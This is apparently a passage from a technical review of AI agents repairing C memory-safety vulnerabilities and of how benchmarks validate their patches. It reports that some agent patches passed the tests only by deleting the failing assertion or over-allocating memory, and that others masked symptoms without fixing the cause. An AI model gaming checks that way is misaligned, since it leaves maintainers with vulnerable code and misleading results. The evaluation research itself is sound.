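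Starting from the crash, an agent could trace the length in four steps:

1. Line 12 writes to `r->name[i]`. The buffer holds 16 bytes, so `i` must have reached 16.
2. Line 11 keeps the loop going while `i` is below `r->length`, so the length must be more than 16.
3. `read_name` doesn't set the length. A search for assignments to `length` leads to line 7, in `read_header`.
4. Line 7 takes the value from the first byte of the file, so anyone who can supply a file can choose it.

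The trace ends at an input that an attacker controls, but the agent still has to find the fault, and no line along the way looks wrong. Line 7 reads the byte correctly, and the loop copies as many characters as the length specifies. The fault is that the program never compares the length with the 16 bytes that `main` reserves for the buffer on line 23. To notice this, the agent has to follow the buffer's size as well as the length.

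It also helps to follow the length forwards from line 7, because an agent that traces only the crashing path would miss the second overflow in `blank_name`.

### Why the trail is hard to follow

In a larger program, the agent may not be able to tell which function ran. C programs often make indirect calls, in which the program stores a function's address in a variable and calls whichever function the variable points to at the time. A line such as `codec->decode(block)` doesn't show which function will run, so the agent has to look for every function that the program could have stored in `decode`. Wang and colleagues say indirect calls led PatchAgent, the earlier repair agent, to look in the wrong place for an out-of-bounds bug in mruby (CVE-2022-1286).

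Functions can also share data without calling each other, as `read_header` and `read_name` do through the record. In a large program, many functions in different files may write to the same field, sometimes through pointers with different names. The agent has to find all of these functions and work out which one wrote to the field last before the crash.

The trail from bad data to its source can disappear when one part of a program encodes data for another. In mruby, for example, a wrong value becomes a few bytes in a long bytecode array, and that array may be all that connects the code that writes the bytes to the code that reads them.

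*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark from another field, gives a rough idea of how much the distance to the cause matters. Agents had to find the step in a data pipeline that introduced an error. GPT-5 was right 88% of the time when the cause was one step away, and 67% when it was three steps away. The weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 38% to 6%. The models tended to trace in the right direction but stop about one step too early. Both models are old, and the newest ones may well do better over the same distances. But an agent reading C code also has to discover the links between steps, which are usually explicit in a data pipeline.

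Looking up related functions helps, though not reliably. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested detection instead of repair, using code from 879 CVEs. Agents that could gather context from other functions were better than models without tools at telling vulnerable code from safe code, but they were still inconsistent and sometimes read too much into the security checks they found.

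### Twenty-four bugs that PatchAgent never fixed

Wang and colleagues ran a pilot study to see where repair agents go wrong. They ran PatchAgent ten times on each bug and picked out the 24 bugs that it failed to patch in all ten runs. PatchAgent starts from the sanitizer report and lets the model decide which code to read. It runs the program only to check its patches. Using the developer patch to define the right place for the fix, Wang and colleagues sorted the 24 bugs by what the agent had done:

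| What PatchAgent did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Never found or examined the right place | 9 |
| Examined the right line, then drifted away and edited other code | 9 |
| Stayed on the right line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash | 6 |

In 15 of the 24 cases, then, the agent failed even though it had read the right line, so directing it to that line would have given it no new information. This fits VulnResolver's results, where better analysis helped more with writing patches than with finding the code to edit.

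Wang and colleagues blame the drift on clutter. As the agent explores, it accumulates long call chains, unrelated files and snippets of code, and loses track of the relevant line. In hunspell, a spelling checker, PatchAgent correctly identified where to fix a buffer overflow but then patched a different place nearby. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot study didn't test it by rerunning the agent with the extra code removed. The agent may also have moved away from the right line because it didn't understand what was wrong with it.

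The 24 bugs are also a small sample of the hardest cases, so the proportions may not hold for other bugs. Wang and colleagues tried a second tool, LoopRepair, on the same bugs. It uses symbolic execution (working through a program with symbols in place of input values) to suggest where to make the fix, but it produced no patches because its symbolic execution engine failed on all 24 programs.

PatchAgent's failures in this study were easy to detect because no run produced a patch that passed the checks. Newer agents can make the same mistakes and still pass. Wang and colleagues also compared OpenAI's Codex with their own agent, Kumushi, both running on GPT-5.2, and described three bugs in detail. For each of these bugs, both agents' patches stopped the PoC and passed both the developers' tests and 12 hours of fuzzing for variants.

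### Stopping short of the cause

One of the three bugs is in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files. Its parser keeps a cursor that marks its position in a text buffer. The crash develops in three functions:

1. **Creation.** The parser fails to enlarge its buffer, and `xmlHaltParser` shuts it down by pointing the cursor at an empty string. The cursor is now at the very start of its buffer, with nothing behind it.
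2. **Underflow.** `xmlParseNCNameComplex` reads a zero and steps the cursor back before trying to load more text. The cursor now points to memory before the empty string.
3. **Crash.** `xmlParseQName`, further up the chain of calls, reads the character at the cursor to see whether it is a colon, and AddressSanitizer stops the program.

The functions in the first two steps have returned by the time of the crash. Codex started from `xmlParseQName`, followed its calls down to `xmlParseNCNameComplex` and found the line that moves the cursor back. It then searched the code for other lines that do the same, found none, and concluded that the bug was limited to that line.

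The search showed that no other line moved the cursor back in that way, but it couldn't show why there was nothing behind the cursor. The cause was one step earlier, in `xmlHaltParser`, which Codex never opened. The sanitizer report did give the file that contained the empty string, but in its description of the memory rather than in the call stack.

Without that fact, Codex treated the bug as a problem in how the parser handles the end of its input. Its patch skips the backward step if the parser has already entered its end-of-file state, and resets the cursor if the parser enters that state while loading more text. But a shutdown that reaches the backward step before the parser has changed state would still cause the underflow.

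Kumushi's prompt included the code of `xmlHaltParser` from the start because its analysis had ranked the function as relevant. Kumushi edited the same part of `xmlParseNCNameComplex` as Codex, but limited the backward step to the distance between the cursor and the start of the buffer, so the cursor can't underflow there whatever state the parser is in. Wang and colleagues class this as a root-cause fix and Codex's patch as a symptom fix, although neither agent changed `xmlHaltParser`. Kumushi learned what condition to enforce by reading the function where the bad state began, even though the best place to enforce it was elsewhere.

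Larger budgets don't seem to prevent agents from stopping too early, since an agent may stop once it has identified what appears to be the bug, even with money left. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit on PatchBench from $5 to $25 per task, the share of tasks solved by Codex, by then running on GPT-5.6 Sol, rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

### Finding the right check and dropping it

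The second bug is in libsndfile, a library for reading and writing audio files. Some WAV files store compressed sound in blocks. Each block has a header of 4 bytes per channel, and the decoding loop processes the rest of the block in groups of the same size, without allowing for a partial group. A stereo file has two channels, so the header and each group are 8 bytes long. A block of 1,024 bytes leaves 1,016 after the header, or exactly 127 groups. If a malformed file gives the block size as 1,020 bytes, 1,012 remain, or 126.5 groups. The loop still starts a 127th group and writes past the end of the buffer for the decoded sound.

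The bad value enters through `ima_reader_init`, which reads the block size from the file before any decoding starts. This function already checks the number of samples per block, but not whether the block size divides evenly.

After reading the decoding loop and `ima_reader_init`, Codex correctly stated the missing condition: the block size, minus the header, should be divisible by 4 times the number of channels. It then read other code connected with decoding, including the encoder and the functions that jump to a position in the file. By the time it wrote the patch, it had dropped the condition. The patch instead adds limits inside the decoding loop so that the program stops writing when the buffer is full. It keeps only one part of the earlier idea, a check that the block is at least as long as its header.

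This patch prevents the overflow in the loop, but the program still accepts a file with an invalid block size. Kumushi put the divisibility check in `ima_reader_init`, so the program now rejects such a file before decoding it.

In libxml2, Codex didn't reach the code that created the bad state. In libsndfile, it reached that code and worked out the right condition, but didn't use it. Fixing the first problem could make the second worse, because showing an agent more code makes it more likely to see the cause but, if Wang and colleagues are right about clutter, also more likely to lose track of it. Kumushi is designed to avoid both problems by choosing 20 functions for the agent to read first.

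The finished patch often doesn't show which failure occurred. Codex's libsndfile patch looks as if the agent never looked outside the decoding loop, and only the record of its run shows that it did. Shen and colleagues reviewed 18 Codex patches that stopped every crash and passed the projects' tests, but the patched programs produced different output from correctly repaired ones. They attribute 15 of these patches to a failure to locate the vulnerable condition, though some of those agents may have come across the condition and moved on.

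Agents that diagnose faults in online services fail in two similar ways. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 runs in which agents looked for the origin of a fault in a network of small programs. In the four agent frameworks it examines most closely, failed runs more often than successful ones strayed from the parts of the system the fault had affected, or left decisive evidence unused. Even agents that named the right origin often couldn't reconstruct how the fault had spread. That gap would matter for a repair agent, because a patch has to cover the other routes that lead from the same fault.

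### A cause with no data-flow link to the crash

The third bug is a mistake in mruby's compiler, separate from CVE-2022-1276. The script `~(:regex or 1*1)` triggers it. Ruby evaluates the part after `or` only when the part before it is false, so the compiler writes a jump that can skip the second part. For `1*1`, it writes a two-byte instruction that loads the number 1. Instead of adding another instruction for the operator `~`, which turns 1 into −2, the compiler then rewrites "load 1" as "load −2", which takes three bytes.

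Suppose the instruction starts at byte 10. At first it occupies bytes 10 and 11, and the compiler sets the jump to go to byte 12, just after it. The rewritten instruction occupies bytes 10 to 12, but the jump still goes to byte 12. The virtual machine lands on the instruction's last byte and treats it as the beginning of a new one. It misreads the bytecode from then on, and soon tries to read the second entry in a table of constants that has only one, at which point AddressSanitizer stops it.

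The compiler uses a function, `no_peephole`, to determine when not to make this kind of rewrite. The developers had omitted the call to it from `gen_uniop`, which handles operators such as `~`.

An agent tracing backwards from the crash would find that the bad table position came from the bytecode. It couldn't trace the value any further, because the program doesn't record which compiler function wrote which byte. A list of the functions that ran before the crash doesn't help much either, since the compiler's functions appear throughout it and `gen_uniop` doesn't stand out. Kumushi, which relies on these kinds of evidence, never found the cause. Instead, it added a symptom fix that checks the table position just before the read.

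Codex succeeded by writing a disassembler during the repair, a program that turns bytecode back into readable instructions. The output showed that the jump was off by one byte, and Codex traced this to a missing call to `no_peephole`. It added this check just before the compiler calls `gen_uniop`, while the developers had put it inside `gen_uniop`. Both patches prevent the faulty rewrite.

So an agent can sometimes trace bad data past a break in the data flow without a specialised tool. Codex could also have run extra code to investigate the libxml2 and libsndfile bugs, but it fixed only the symptoms. Three chosen examples can't show how often Codex does this extra investigation.

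### Three faults in two files

Each case so far began with one mistake, but in *AgenticRepair*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerability that began with three. It is CVE-2021-30027 in md4c, a parser for the text format Markdown. The parser uses uninitialized memory, which means it reads memory before the program has stored anything there and gets whatever bytes were left over. According to Debian's *CVE-2021-30027* entry, an attacker can make the program fail with a malformed document.

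| File | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| `md4c.c` | The macro `CH` fetches a character without checking that its position is inside the document | Return a zero for any position past the end |
| `md4c.c` | The parser never initializes a structure in which two fields share one unit of memory | Set the structure to zero before using it |
| `md2html.c` | The program that runs the parser reserves its text buffer with `malloc`, which leaves old bytes in place | Use `calloc`, which fills the buffer with zeros |

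The second fault depends on how the compiler lays out data. To write one of the two fields, the processor has to read the whole unit, change half of it and write it back, so it also reads the leftover bytes in the other half. The line of C code that sets the field doesn't show this read.

The first and third faults work together across the two files. `md2html.c` reserves a buffer that the document only partly fills. The parser then reads past the end of the document and picks up old bytes from the unused part. An agent can see the bad read in the parser, but the code that left those bytes there is in another file and finished running earlier. Fu and colleagues argue that agents can't find the source of the bytes without a tool that records where each piece of memory came from. They use the case to motivate their own tool, which gathers such records, rather than to test how often other agents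 fail.

The case also shows that an agent can trace a value too far. The old bytes come from the `malloc` call, but if it were changed to `calloc`, the parser would still read past the end of the document and would just find zeros there. Any other program that used the parser with its own buffer could still have the problem. Of the two repairs, only the check in `CH` stops the parser from reading past the end. Debian's entry also places the vulnerability in the parser, in the function `md_analyze_line`, and doesn't mention `md2html.c`.

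### What a single crash can't show

All of these traces start from one crash and require choosing which value to follow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContraFix* that a single crashing run doesn't contain enough information to make that choice. Many variables hold values at the moment of the crash, and one of them may have caused it while the others are unrelated. An agent that can't tell them apart tends to fall back on a general precaution, such as checking for a null pointer.

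Liu and colleagues propose comparing the crash with a nearly identical run that doesn't crash. Their example is CVE-2018-12248, a buffer overflow in mruby's virtual machine, for which every tool they compared with their own edited the wrong file. A script that passes 62 arguments runs safely, and one that passes 63 crashes. Of the four variables at the crash site that could be the cause, only the argument count, `argc`, differs between the two runs. The virtual machine needs space for at least `argc + 2` values before it handles the arguments, and it hadn't reserved enough.

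The same comparison would help with the invented record reader. A file with a length of 16 runs safely, and one with a length of 17 crashes. The buffer size is the same in both runs, so the agent can rule out a change in size and focus on the length. The loop counter `i` also reaches a higher number in the crashing run, but it isn't the cause. The agent still has to read the code to see that `i` depends on the length, and then trace the length back to `read_header`. Comparing runs helps the agent identify which value to trace, but not which function should have rejected it.

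The failures of Liu and colleagues' tool, ContraFix, give their argument some support. For each bug, the tool tries to build a matched pair of inputs, one that causes the same type of error as the original and one that runs normally. It built a pair for 175 of the 200 original SEC-bench cases. Liu and colleagues attribute 22 of the tool's 32 failures to not tracing the root cause, and 20 of those were among the 25 cases without a matched pair. The other two had a pair, but the fault extended over several files, beyond the code the tool was monitoring.

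Tracing therefore failed in 80% of cases without a pair and about 1% of cases with one. The lack of a pair probably explains only part of this difference. Liu and colleagues had the most trouble building pairs for programs that process their input in several complex stages, and bugs in those programs are likely harder to trace anyway. The 1% may also be too low, because SEC-bench counts symptom fixes as successes.

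## How a patch is tested

SEC-bench counts a symptom fix as a success because it only replays the original PoC. Other benchmarks use stricter checks, but these need more inputs, a correct patch for comparison, or an expert's time. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest, and the result each would give for two faulty edits to the invented record reader. One edit stops the copying in `read_name` at 16 characters, and the other makes `read_header` reject every length of 16 or more.

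| Check | What goes in | Stop copying at 16 | Reject 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoC replay | The file that caused the crash | Passes | Passes |
| Existing tests | Whatever the project already tested | Passes | Fails only if a test uses a 16-character name |
| PoC variants | Other files that overflow the buffer | Fails if one has the letter B | Passes |
| Developers' new tests | Cases written along with the real fix | Fails if a test expects the program to reject the bad file | Fails only if a test uses a 16-character name |
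| Output comparison | Valid files, run through the patched program and a correct version | Passes | Fails if one has a 16-character name |
| Expert review | The code of the patch | Should fail | Should fail |

PoC variants can expose the symptom fix and output comparison can expose the regression, so a thorough automatic test needs both.

### Replaying the crash

PoC replay catches patches that don't stop the crash, and it rarely rejects a good one. Among the 734 results Le and colleagues examined, only one patched program still crashed on the PoC but passed the developers' tests.

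Replay also removes many wrong patches with little effort. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) introduced small errors into correct patches, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one limit. Of the 496 wrong patches this produced, 245 failed the replay and the other 251 stopped the crash.

Some bugs don't crash the program every time, so one run may not be enough. Le and colleagues therefore run each PoC ten times. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in systemd, the Linux service manager, that crashed the program only on the second run, so a single run would have passed the unpatched program.

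### The project's existing tests

Many projects have a test suite that developers run after every change. Running it on the patched program catches patches that break something the tests cover. It misses any other damage, and the code around an undiscovered bug may have no tests.

One of Sarker and Lahiri's wrong patches removed a feature and still passed the developers' tests. OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, converted a name into a number and used it as a position in an array without checking that the array was long enough. The patch reversed the test for whether the conversion had succeeded. It compiled and stopped the crash, but only because the program now stopped processing every name it could convert, including all the valid ones, before it reached the array.

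Existing tests also did little to separate stronger models from weaker ones in Le and colleagues' experiment. Of the patches from the oldest of three Claude models, 97.3% passed these tests, compared with 94.6% for each of the newer two. But the share that passed the tests written for the real fix rose by 17 percentage points across the three models.

### PoC variants found by fuzzing

PoC variants catch a patch that blocks only the route taken by the original PoC. They miss a patch that makes the program produce wrong output without crashing, and the fuzzer may not find every route in the time available. Codex's symptom fixes in libxml2 and libsndfile, described in the previous section, survived 12 hours of fuzzing.

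AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, was an early benchmark to show how far scores could fall under stricter checks. It contains 136 vulnerabilities from ARVO. Meta tested its simple patch generator with several models on 113 of the easier ones. Each model produced patches that compiled and stopped the crash for about 60% of the bugs. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. Only 5–11% of the bugs had a patch that passed both checks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

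Those models are now old, and the generator could edit only functions on the call stack, so the final scores are weak evidence about current agents. The size of the drop is still informative because both figures are for the same patches.

Fuzzing alone would have caught far fewer of the mistakes. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the ten minutes of fuzzing and accepted only five. Shen and colleagues suggest that one reason is that an ordinary fuzzer tries to reach as much of the program as possible, so it spends little time near the vulnerability and seldom finds another input that triggers it.

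### Tests that developers wrote with the fix

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test for it. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to build PVBench, a benchmark of 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. The tests usually start from the PoC but also specify what the program should do instead of crashing.

How a test checks a patch depends on the program. The test that PHP's developers added for the `range()` bug runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the result with an exact list of ten numbers, so the defensive patch described in the first section fails. For HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, the test calls a series of library functions and checks what each one returns. The call that used to crash must now return an error code. For the Python interpreter, the test is a Python script that calls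 `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`, which used to cause a crash, and passes only if Python raises a `TypeError`.

Yu and colleagues ran three repair tools on PVBench. They ran each tool with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, making five attempts per bug with each combination. In total, 2,952 patches stopped the crash and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across combinations.

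The outcome depended heavily on the bug. For 28% of the bugs, up to 30 attempts produced patches that passed the basic tests, but none that passed the new ones. Running a tool again on these bugs and keeping whatever passed the basic tests would only have produced more wrong patches that looked correct. For another 31%, every patch that passed the basic tests also passed the new ones.

A patch can also pass the developers' tests and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues checked the 1,702 patches they classed as passing against the developers' own patches. They judged 74% to be equivalent to the developers' and 16% to be correct but slower or harder to follow. The remaining 10% bypassed a check without fixing the problem. Some of these reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that a bad index would still land inside the buffer, and others deleted the assertion that had failed.

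A developer's test usually covers only a few inputs that the developer thought of. Testers can use many more by comparing the patched program's output with that of a correctly repaired program, which provides the expected answer for each input.

### Comparing output with a correct version

The evaluator runs benign inputs through the patched program and through a version with a reference patch, then looks for differences. This comparison can catch a patch that changes the program's behaviour without causing a crash. Its results depend on how well the inputs exercise the patched code and on which differences the evaluator counts as failures.

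Meta compared the programs' internal state. Since the two patches may change different functions, its script finds the nearest function that leads to both, then uses a debugger to compare the arguments, return values and local variables there. Of the 44 patches that experts had reviewed, this check passed all five correct ones and rejected 32 of the 39 wrong ones, so seven of the 12 patches that passed were wrong.

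Shen and colleagues object that two correct programs can reach the same result through different internal states, so Meta's method may reject good patches. Meta's sample contained only five good patches, too few to settle the matter. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues compared the program's final output, such as a decoded value or a file.

### PatchBench's full validation

PatchBench combines PoC variants, output comparison and the project's tests. Before testing any agent's patch, Shen and colleagues generate the inputs in two stages of fuzzing, each ten minutes long, on the unpatched program:

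1. **Directed fuzzing.** A tool called ConcFuzz starts from the PoC. It makes inputs that follow the same path through the program up to some branch and then diverge. Some still trigger the vulnerability, while others run normally but pass through code that a patch is likely to change.
2. **General fuzzing.** The project's usual fuzzer starts from a small set of inputs derived from the PoC and explores the program more widely.

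The directed stage found most of the PoC variants, with a median of 33 new ones per vulnerability, compared with four from the general stage. This supports Shen and colleagues' argument that ordinary fuzzing is a poor test for symptom fixes.

Every input is then run on both the unpatched program and a version with the reference patch. Inputs that trigger the reported crash only in the unpatched program join the original proof of concept (PoC) in the crashing set. Inputs that trigger no sanitizer error in either version go into the benign set.

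An agent's patch meets the security condition if no input in the crashing set triggers a sanitizer error. It must pass three more checks to meet the semantic condition, which concerns the program's intended behaviour. The last column gives the average pass rate across the eleven agents.

| Semantic check | What the patched program must do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer regression | Run every benign input without a sanitizer error | 95.7% |
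| Output state | Produce the same output as the repaired version on benign inputs | 75.5% |
| Unit tests | Pass every project test that the repaired version passes | 79.9% |

On average, 63.4% of results passed all three. New memory errors on benign inputs were rare, so a crash detector would have missed most of the regressions.

The output check takes some work to set up for each program. Shen and colleagues modify the code that feeds inputs to the program so that it also records the result. They run the repaired version three times on each input and discard any input whose output varies. Random mutations tend to produce files that the program rejects immediately, leaving nothing useful to compare. In such cases, a script wraps the random data in the minimum structure the program will accept. For RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, the script turns the data into a valid file describing a molecule.

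On average, 83.1% of patches passed PoC replay, but agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when all of these checks were applied. Using replay alone would have overstated their success by a factor of 1.83.

Ranking agents by PoC replay alone would have been misleading. OpenHands with GPT-5 had the fourth-highest replay score, at 96.2%, but ranked eighth under full validation, at 42.3%. OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash passed the replay in only 77.9% of tasks but passed full validation in 44.1%. An agent that stops more crashes may simply be more likely to add a check wherever the program fails.

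When Shen and colleagues removed only the output check, the average score rose by 8.1 percentage points, so the other checks account for most of the gap of about 38 points between PoC replay and full validation. The patches that only the output check caught seem to have been wrong, since Shen and colleagues read all 18 such patches by Codex and found that none had fixed the vulnerability.

### Expert review

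An expert can read a patch and judge whether it removes the fault, including on code paths that no test input reaches. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge checked submitted patches by hand after the contest, so a system could not win points just by passing the automatic tests.

Zhang, Park and colleagues later measured how much difference such a review makes. They gave two agents, Claude Code and a simpler one called MultiRetrieval, the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted for the final. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a close substitute. Two experts then reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests:

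| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Rejected by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) |

The experts found faults that these checks were not designed to detect. One patch avoided a crash by deleting a call that freed memory, so the program leaked memory instead.

The review took one person-week per agent. At that rate, checking the eleven agents on PatchBench's 213 tasks by hand would take most of a year. Expert review is therefore too slow for routine scoring, but it is useful for checking a sample or measuring how reliable an automatic test is.

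Experts also disagree, and *PATCHEVAL* criticises human review as subjective and hard to reproduce. Yu and colleagues found that several earlier studies relied on manual comparison without publishing their criteria.

A reviewer's judgement may also depend on who they think wrote the patch. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four vulnerabilities. Language models had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers falsely said that a person had written one of the two and let the participant choose again. Most participants ignored this information, but there were signs of a tendency to switch to the supposedly human patch, and some participants admitted to the bias.

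Cheaper alternatives to expert review can misjudge a patch. Some studies score a patch by how closely its text resembles the developers' patch, but a correct fix may look quite different, and a nearly identical patch may contain a fatal error. *PATCHEVAL* tested language models as judges in 2025 and found that they often overlooked syntax errors and gave too much weight to superficial similarity.

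### When the test or the reference is wrong

So far, the main problem has been wrong patches that pass the tests. A correct patch can also fail strict tests, especially tests based on one particular fix.

Some PoC tests in PatchEval, a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, were adapted from tests that projects wrote for their own fixes, so a different but valid fix could fail them. On 24 July 2026, the benchmark's developers released *PatchEval-Verified* (2026), with revised tests for all 230 vulnerabilities that PatchEval can run. The new tests are meant to check whether an attack still works, regardless of how the agent tried to prevent it. Some are also stricter, so the original fix for a vulnerability may now fail.

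The best score on PatchEval was 23.0% in November 2025, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.9% on the revised version. Since both the model and the tests changed, these figures don't show how many correct patches the old tests rejected.

PVBench may have a similar weakness. One of its libxml2 tests, for example, checks for the exact error message that the developers expected, so a patch that rejected the same bad file with a differently worded message would fail. Yu and colleagues sorted all 1,250 failures by type of mistake, but they classed a patch as "incorrect root cause" if it changed a different function from the developers' patch. As the libxml2 repair in the previous section showed, a good fix can be in a different function from the original mistake. The 42.3% figure therefore probably includes some valid patches, though the review doesn't show how many.

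Evaluation software can record a correct patch as a failure even when the tests are fair. Le and colleagues give an example from Fiber, a web framework written in Go. An agent fixed the vulnerability correctly and extended one of the project's tests to cover it. The developers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the evaluator tried to add the developers' version, the two sets of changes conflicted, and it recorded the patch as a failure. In one full run, such conflicts affected about 32% of cases. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

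The developers' patch can be wrong too. Shen and colleagues found an example in Skia, a graphics library. ARVO lists a commit as the fix for a buffer overflow, but the commit only changed the size of a value. This altered how the fuzzing setup interpreted its input, so the PoC stopped crashing the program even though the faulty code was still there. An evaluator that used this commit as a reference would compare agents' patches with a program that was still vulnerable, so Shen and colleagues checked every reference patch in PatchBench by hand.

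PatchBench's own validation still passes some wrong patches. In a manual review, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of Codex's passing patches left the root cause partly unfixed, as did 6.8% of those by Atlantis, a system built for the AI Cyber Challenge. These patches made broad changes to the surrounding code, and none of the generated inputs exposed the resulting problems. Counting them as failures would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%. This correction is much smaller than the one from replacing PoC replay with full validation, so PatchBench's scores seem reasonably close to what an expert would find.

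### Testing without a reference patch

A maintainer with a newly reported vulnerability can replay the PoC, run the existing tests and fuzz the patched program. But the strongest automatic checks all depend on a fix that doesn't exist yet. The maintainer has no developer-written test for the fix and no repaired program to compare outputs with. Fuzzed inputs are also harder to sort, because the maintainer can't use a repaired version to tell variants of this vulnerability from crashes with another cause.

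Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one instead. A patch should usually leave the program's behaviour unchanged on inputs that never caused a crash. Sarker and Lahiri tested this idea on the 251 wrong patches that had passed PoC replay and on 134 correct ones. They caught 6% of the wrong patches when they ran benign inputs and looked only for new crashes or build failures, and 64% when they also compared the values that the affected function wrote to its variables.

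This result depended on the choice of inputs. When the inputs were random changes to the PoC, the comparison caught only 10% of the wrong patches. It caught 64% when Sarker and Lahiri had Claude Opus 4.6 study each patch and propose inputs on which the two programs might behave differently. Counting a patch as wrong whenever the model could describe such an input and the resulting difference, without running anything, caught 79%. However, the researchers had made the wrong patches by adding small errors to correct ones, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

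The comparison also raised false alarms for 18% of the correct patches. Developers sometimes change what a program does on inputs that never caused a crash. In another OpenSC bug, the program used memory after freeing it when a function returned zero. The developers fixed this and also made the program stop with an error when the function returned a negative number, where previously it had carried on without crashing. Only the developers can say whether such a change is intended, so Sarker and Lahiri treat each alarm as a reason for someone to review the patch.

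Symptom fixes are harder to detect with this method because they often don't change the program's behavior on benign inputs. With the edit that stops copying at 16, the invented `read_name` handles every valid file exactly as it did before the patch, so the comparison would not reveal a problem.

For CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, the comparison could favour the wrong patch. The agent's patch would pass because it still lets some string assignments run with the wrong arguments, as the unpatched program does. The developers' patch would raise an alarm because it corrects the arguments, which changes the output.

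## Patches that stop one crash and leave the fault

On PatchBench, when a patch passes PoC replay but fails the fuller tests, the most common reason is an incomplete local check. The agent adds a few lines near the location in the sanitizer report, which stop the reported crash but don't protect other code that the same bad value can reach.

### How a local guard works

Shen and colleagues describe four common forms of local guard: a bounds check, an early return, a resize and a null check. The first three could go into `read_name` in the invented record reader, where a length of 40 overflows a 16-byte buffer. A bounds check would stop copying after 16 characters. An early return would exit the function before copying if the length was above 16. A resize would make the buffer large enough for all 40 characters. Each would stop the reported crash but leave the overflow in `blank_name`.

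A null check can also stop one crash without fixing the fault. The program skips the access when the pointer is null, but the code that should have set the pointer still doesn't set it, so the next function to use it may crash.

In PatchBench's task 22320, a buffer overflow in the chemistry toolkit RDKit, the program wrote past the end of a vector, a C++ array that can grow. Codex enlarged the vector immediately before the write, so that vector could no longer overflow and the PoC ran without an error. But the patch didn't fix the malformed values that caused the overflow. With other crashing inputs, the same values reached different arrays later in the program. Enlarging those arrays too would have required finding every one of them, and the values would still have been wrong.

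Shen and colleagues read the failed patches of three agents and counted how many followed this pattern:

| Agent | Patches that stopped the original crash | Of these, failed the fuller tests | Of the failures, incomplete local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 81 | 41 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 | 87 | 47 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 | 72 | 39 |

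Incomplete local checks therefore account for about half of each agent's failures and 20–24% of the patches that stopped the crash. The share is similar for all three agents, although the Gemini agent stopped far fewer crashes. It is probably higher than for ordinary bugs, because PatchBench includes only bugs that developers fixed outside the crash stack, and a guard near the crash is more likely to be wrong for those bugs.

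Testing with PoC variants alone would have missed some of these patches. Only 33 of Codex's patches stopped the original crash but failed on a variant, so at least eight of its 41 incomplete checks must have stopped every variant too. Those patches failed because the patched program produced the wrong output or failed a unit test.

### Nine kinds of symptom fix

Adding a guard at the crash site is only one way a patch can leave the fault in place. Wang and colleagues had security researchers read 305 patches by Codex and Kumushi that had all passed PoC replay, the developers' tests and 12 hours of fuzzing. Three raters judged each patch, and a majority considered 57 to be symptom fixes (34 of Codex's 153 patches and 23 of Kumushi's 152). The team then sorted these 57 by their main flaw.

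| Kind | What the patch does | Codex | Kumushi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Adds a check right at the failing operation and leaves the earlier bad state alone | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Downstream guard | Protects one function that calls the faulty code or uses its result, but not others like it | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Value masking | Hides a bad value by capping it or substituting a default or dummy | 4 | 4 | 8 |
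| Corrupt-state tolerance | Detects or puts up with corrupted data after the program has created it | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Trigger block | Rejects inputs that look like the PoC, without enforcing the general rule | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Incomplete coverage | Fixes one crash location but misses another path from the same cause | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lifetime masking | Keeps an object in memory so that an old pointer to it still works | 2 | 1 | 3 |
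| Wrong location | Changes code that did not contribute to the crash, or fixes a different bug | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ineffective guard | Adds a check that can never take effect or that tests the wrong condition | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the record reader, a check in `main` just before the call to `read_name` would be a downstream guard, because the call to `blank_name` would have no such check. Rejecting only files that give a length of exactly 40 would be a trigger block, and a length of 41 would still cause an overflow. Lifetime masking applies to use-after-free bugs. The patched program never releases the object, so the old pointer remains valid, but the code that kept the pointer too long is unchanged.

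Crash-site and downstream guards make up just over half of the 57. Codex's libsndfile patch, described earlier, and Kumushi's check on the table position in mruby are both crash-site guards. Codex's libxml2 patch is an example of corrupt-state tolerance because it resets the cursor after the parser has moved it out of bounds.

Whether a patch fixes the root cause or only a symptom is partly a matter of judgement. On average, pairs of raters agreed on 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. The difference between the two agents' totals is small enough to be due to chance.

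### The same flaw in a neighbouring function

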